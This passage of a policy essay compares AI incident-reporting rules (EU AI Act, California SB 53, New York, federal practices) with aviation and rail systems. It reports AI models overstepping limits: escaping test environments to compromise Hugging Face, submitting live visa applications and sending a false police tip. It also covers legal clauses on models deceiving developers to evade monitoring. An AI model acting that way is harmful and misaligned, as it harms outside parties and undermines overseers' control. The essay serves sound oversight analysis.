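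Bommasani and colleagues also suggest exempting developers from the duty to report if they test a model thoroughly before release and publish a summary. That would be a mistake, because a company can't test for harms that nobody anticipated, and revealing those harms is one reason Bommasani and colleagues value incident reporting.

### Learning and accountability

Dixon and Frase expect their system both to teach people how AI fails and to hold companies accountable. Wei and Heim doubt that one system can do both. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare, and described the systems by seven features: the goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the incident came to harm, whether the law requires a report, whether the reporter stays anonymous, and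 what happens after a report.

The goal of a reporting system affects most other choices about its design. An agency that wants to learn from incidents looks for candid accounts of small failures, so it makes reporting voluntary, keeps names confidential and shares the lessons widely. An agency that wants to hold a company responsible needs to know which company was involved and have the power to demand reports of serious harm, investigate and penalise. Someone who expects a fine will not volunteer a candid account. Wei and Heim conclude that systems serving both goals are rare, and that a government wanting both may have to build more than one system.

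This is less damaging to the hybrid than it first appears, because the three channels need not all lead to the same office. Wei and Heim themselves list CSET's common standard as one way to move information between separate systems. Their rule also has partial exceptions, such as MedWatch, the drug regulator's reporting system. MedWatch has different forms for different reporters, and by one estimate manufacturers who are legally required to report supply 90 percent of the reports in its database. One regulator can evidently run both kinds of channel, although the voluntary side may stay small.

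But a shared form is not enough to keep the reporting channels separate. The follow-up's template would ask a company that reports voluntarily to describe the mechanism of harm, the safeguards that failed and everyone affected, which is information a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer would want. Whether companies fill in those fields will depend on who may use the answers, and the follow-up proposes no rule on that. The underlying question was still open in 2026, when Pustozerova and colleagues, Frase among them, wrote that the precise goal of incident reporting "remains undefined". They listed reproducing the failure, auditing, assessing liability and supplying evidence for a court as possible goals.

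### A regulator or a neutral body

Aviation shows what a body that receives incident reports can achieve without the power to punish. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same location. The crew reported it to United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines' pilots. NASA's *ASRS* traces the idea of a national system to that failure, which is also the best argument for Dixon and Frase's insistence that companies report incidents externally.

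The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) saw that pilots would not confide in the agency that enforced the rules against them. It therefore paid NASA, a research body with no power over airlines, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) from 1976. NASA removes the names of people and companies from each report, and FAA rules give the reporter limited immunity. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberately unsafe acts. Aviation groups, including unions, helped design the system and recommended it to their members. NASA also shares lessons from the reports with the aviation community, and by the early 2000s its monthly safety bulletin went to more than 80,000 people.

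According to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, the system has now collected over 2 million reports. That figure reflects trust in the system, but it can't be used to count aviation hazards because NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample. ASRS also doesn't hold anyone to account, since it is neither an enforcement system nor a whistleblowing one, according to slides from NASA (2021).

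The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) copied the model in 2007 as the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, again with NASA receiving the reports. By August 2022, only 23 of nearly 800 railways had joined, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022). Those 23 employed nearly a quarter of eligible workers, but none of the largest freight railways took part. Railways that stayed out said they had similar systems of their own or were worried about confidentiality.

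The aviation figure counts reports from individuals and the railway figure counts companies, which probably explains much of the contrast between them. A pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline. A railway worker is protected only if the employer has signed an agreement with the FRA and the unions because, as NASA explains, the waiver covers discipline by the railway as well as enforcement by the government. Any railway company could therefore block this protection for its workers by refusing to sign.

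Public pressure did not get most of the largest freight railways to take part in the voluntary safety program. Rail unions asked the FRA in February 2023 to make them join, Trains Magazine (2023) reported. All seven agreed the following month to join voluntarily, according to Vantuono, in *AAR*. *Freight Railroads Don't Join Voluntary Safety Program, Report Finds* recounts that the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism later found that only two, BNSF and Norfolk Southern, had begun even limited trials. The center also found that a federal working group set up to encourage membership had disbanded.

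Wei and Heim think AI may turn out more like the railways than aviation. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details, and their staff have almost no unions to help run a scheme. Harms from general-purpose AI also cross many industries, so there is no equivalent of the small aviation community that built ASRS together. Licensing seems to be another important difference. Immunity from the FAA is valuable to pilots because they can lose their licences, but AI engineers have no licence to lose and, like railway workers, mainly have their employers to fear. A neutral agency could promise AI engineers confidentiality, but little else without a law that binds employers.

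Regulators can demand reports, check them and order a remedy, and Wei and Heim cite evidence that public reports to regulators have made products safer. But regulators may also have a motive not to search closely for incidents, since finding many reflects badly on the agency that was supposed to prevent them.

European aviation combines mandatory reporting with protection for those who report. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and other listed staff to report events that pose a significant risk to safety, including those that caused no harm. Staff must report within 72 hours, and an employer that receives a report has another 72 hours to pass it to the authority. Other events can be reported voluntarily. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, and governments generally may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learn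 of only through a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies.

This regulation already combines two of the three channels, and it protects individuals without excusing companies. A similar AI law could protect an engineer who reports a failure and still hold the developer responsible for it. It would not cover reports from the public, though, because the regulation is designed for people who work in aviation.

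### Where the public actually complains

A government website for citizen reports would probably get little use. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time, the manufacturer 26 percent, and a government agency only 10 percent. For AI, the closest equivalent of the retailer is the company whose name is on the chatbot.

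Companies can't replace these complaints with their own monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A law could require companies to take complaints and forward the serious ones, while keeping a public channel for people whom the company ignores. Dixon and Frase leave complaints to companies out of their framework. The public channel should be a single point of contact. The US Coast Guard already runs one for oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies, and passes each report to the right agency, so callers don't need to know which agency is responsible.

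### An illustration: the Tessa chatbot

The table shows how a hybrid system might have handled the case of Tessa, the eating-disorder charity's chatbot. The reports in it are hypothetical.

| Reporter | What they could have reported | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The software version and any recent changes, the tests before release, the safeguards that failed, and other customers using the same software | The central authority, as a compulsory report if the duty covered the case and a voluntary one if not |
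| The charity | How long Tessa ran and for how many people, the complaints it received, and the decision to withdraw it | The same authority, with a copy to the developer |
| A user | The advice, the date, a screenshot and any effect on their health | The charity, which would forward it, or the public channel |

An employee of the developer who knew of an ignored warning would need a fourth route, to a body like NASA that protects names.

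Whether anyone would have had to report Tessa depends on the definition of an incident. Dixon and Frase list it as an incident, yet they describe advice that "could harm people seeking help", which is only a near miss by their 2024 definition. Under the 2025 follow-up, the developer and the charity might both have had to report, whether or not a user became ill. If the duty covered only proven injury, neither would have had to report unless someone could show that the advice had made a person's illness worse, which is very hard to show with an eating disorder. The authority would then have depended on a user to come forward, and most users would have complained to the charity instead.

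## What do the reporting rules of 2026 catch and miss?

In March 2024 only China had AI reporting rules in force. By December 2026 the European Union and California had them too, New York and Illinois had passed laws that take effect at the start of 2027, and the White House was demanding reports without a statute requiring them. Sidhu and colleagues describe the terms of the European, Californian and New York laws, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) adds New York's 72-hour deadline.

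| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
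| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report |
| New York, amended RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident, as California defines it | 72 hours | State authorities |
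| China, generative AI rules | Providers of services to the public | Illegal content or illegal use | Promptly | The responsible authorities |
| White House demand, October 2026 | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Federal officials |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October 2026 | Developers that choose to | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | The three agencies |

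### Europe's two duties

The EU Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition excludes near misses. Because it includes breaches of fundamental rights law, a hiring system that discriminates can cause a serious incident without injuring anyone, and no American rule in the table covers such a case.

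Providers of high-risk systems can meet Article 73's short deadlines by filing an incomplete report and finishing it later, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. They must then investigate the incident themselves. Until they tell the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that would spoil a later search for causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says the reporting duty should give authorities early warning and hold providers accountable. Wei and Heim doubted that one system could do both.

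Article 73 may have little practical effect yet. The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The duty to report incidents is further along for general-purpose models. It applies to those that reach a defined level of capability or that the Commission designates as posing systemic risks, for example to democratic processes or public security, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Developers have had to report since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine them a year later, as described in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The AI Office, which enforces this part of the Act, can now also demand access to a model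 or ask its provider to withdraw it. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

"Without undue delay" is vague, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission has also published a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may make companies a little more candid, though it does not stop anyone from using the facts in a report against them.

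*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that reports under the two articles go to different authorities and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. Europe therefore has the common definition that Dixon and Frase wanted, but no common record of incidents.

### The American states and China

California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

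1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. SB 53 reserves the term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
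4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. The law doesn't cover a model that escapes its developer's control and hurts nobody, unless the model also deceives the developer in the way the clause describes.

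SB 53 requires developers to report incidents and encourages them to report similar ones involving their less advanced models. It also directs the emergency office to create a reporting channel for the public. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied reports to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended Act adopts California's definition, and Illinois's SB 315 uses essentially the same one. Both set a 72-hour deadline, which is shorter than California's. That will matter only for events that meet the definition, and Fischer and Presta find that none of the recent cases of AI agents breaking out of their tests clearly met it.

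Researchers disagree on whether China has a comparable duty. Wei and Heim wrote that in July 2025 China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues recognised only the EU, California and New York. The disagreement is probably over what counts as an incident. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which the CSET brief surveyed, do not require a report when a model malfunctions or escapes a test. Since November 2025, separate Chinese rules that are not specific to AI have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours.

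### The federal government

Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no federal statute generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and state data breach laws also apply to AI companies. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in its own tests may have no clear duty to tell the public if no data leaked and no investor or consumer lost anything. A bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

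The executive branch moved faster. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) At its first formal meeting a few days later, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting to federal officials (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). No statute backs the demand, so compliance seems to depend on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

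A day later, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal standards body NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology) published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train and test advanced AI agents. Their central term is "control incident", an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but it is not primarily a control incident if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving.

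The agencies define near misses separately, as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and they offer channels for sharing information about both. They also recommend that developers keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence, find root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. These practices cover much of what the state laws miss, but a company that doesn't want to disclose an incident can ignore them.

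### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly that month and notified the EU's AI Office. It published a detailed report on 26 August, and it allowed METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to investigate.

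According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, safety experts who investigated found that OpenAI's team had already noticed abnormal communications during tests in May but let training continue. Near-miss reporting systems are meant to collect such warnings, but no law required anyone to report this one.

California's reporting law, SB 53, gave the state no right to a report on the breach. Officials said the breach did not meet the threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Loss of control is on the law's list of reportable incidents, but this one had injured nobody. In August, OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

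The state's attorney general then used other powers. He subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*), and in November he sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the breach (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Officials can obtain more through a subpoena than from an incident report, but only once they have heard about the incident some other way.

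The AI Office learned of the breach from OpenAI. It judged the documents the company had volunteered insufficient and sent a formal request for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also received a request after its agents gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The Commission has publicly confirmed sending requests to leading developers, though its technology chief did not name the two companies in her speech on the subject, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

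OpenAI did not report every such event to the EU. In May, its models had also left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received a formal report. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

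### Would Europe hear about the next one?

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare, 2026), Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. Fischer and Presta are less sure that OpenAI had to report the breach, since it killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and arguably neither violated fundamental rights nor did serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

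The rules could also miss a destructive incident if the model involved has not been released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu takes this to mean that the reporting duty may not cover a model still in internal tests, and says that the OpenAI models involved were not meant for release. The Commission maintains that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found legal experts divided on how far the AI Office's powers extend to unreleased models. One, Gianmarco Gori, described the Act as product legislation built around placing things on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still apply to models a company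 never releases.

The Commission's reading suits a law about systemic risk better, because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. That reading is easiest to defend for a model that the company later releases, and hardest for an experimental one that never leaves the laboratory. Until a court or the legislature settles the matter, a company that wants to avoid reporting has a respectable legal argument, and the AI Office depends partly on companies' goodwill.

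### The visa applications

The second case did less harm, but the law was no better suited to it. Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The model instead submitted incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website, one in May 2026 and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised.

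The government learned of the episode from Anthropic's voluntary report, and the public learned of it in October, when the company disclosed it along with other unintended actions by its models. These reports led the White House to demand immediate disclosure, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Anthropic also revised its evaluation process.

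California's definition did not apply because no one was hurt, and a few unfinished forms would hardly count as a serious incident in Europe. Hoefer thinks the case looks much like a control incident under the federal practices, which appeared afterwards. The case still deserves attention because a model that uses a live government site when it should be practising could do the same on a site where submissions take effect immediately.

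Anthropic's disclosures also revealed a problem with deadlines. Another of its models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, who criticised the delay. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, and legal deadlines generally start when a company discovers an incident. Shortening California's 15 days to New York's 72 hours would therefore have saved at most a few days out of more than two months. A duty to monitor tests closely would probably have helped more.

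Even a company that knows about an incident may not know whom to tell. Fischer and Presta recount how an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. They say OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

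### What GovAI would change

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, concludes that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report such incidents, that anyone independent investigates them, or that the industry learns from them. Its most telling evidence is that the recent cases became public through independent researchers, AI companies, the firms they had breached and government evaluators, rather than through a reporting system. Regulators can keep reports confidential, so the systems may have received some, but other developers did not learn of the incidents from those systems.

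The Hugging Face case supports GovAI's criticism of investigations too. GovAI credits the voluntary investigations with concrete lessons but says their limited scope left important questions unanswered. Europe did not require OpenAI to admit an independent investigator or to share lessons routinely with its competitors. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) finds a similar weakness in the American state laws, which require a report but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep.

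GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Its proposals would require independent investigations of the most serious events, specify which data developers must preserve, and make it easier to trace an AI agent to whoever runs it. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures and share the lessons. GovAI also suggests piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early, to encourage candour.

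The safe harbour addresses the risk, which the CSET template left open, that lawyers will use a candid report against the company that filed it. Overly generous protection would let a company escape liability by reporting its own failures, so starting with a pilot programme is sensible. Starting with aviation's rule, which protects the individual reporter but not the company, would be safer still.

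### Measured against the CSET proposal

California's SB 53 comes closest on paper to the hybrid that Dixon and Frase proposed, with a mandatory reporting channel, a voluntary one and one for the public. But all three accept only critical safety incidents, so the voluntary and public channels cannot collect the harms that the mandatory one misses. For example, harm to a user from a chatbot like Tessa would not qualify for reporting to California's emergency office under this law.

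Europe also lets anyone complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act. Like China's complaint system, this channel is for alleged rule-breaking, so it may not cover harms that break no rule. The new federal arrangements are for developers and do not include the public.

The central standard exists only in part. California, New York and Illinois have nearly the same definition because legislators copied it, as there was no federal authority to set one, but reports will go to separate state authorities. The federal practices use a different term for a different set of events, most of which fall below the states' threshold, so state and federal records will be hard to combine.

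None of these rules creates an independent investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board. The AI Office can demand documents and examine models, but it is also the regulator, and METR investigated with OpenAI's permission. The tamper-resistant logs in the federal practices resemble the flight recorder that Dixon and Frase suggested, but companies can choose whether to keep them.

The widest gap is in whom the rules cover. Dixon and Frase wanted reports from "relevant AI actors" across the economy, but the American state laws apply to a handful of companies. None of these laws requires an incident report from an American employer whose hiring software rejects people unfairly, or from the firm that sold the software.
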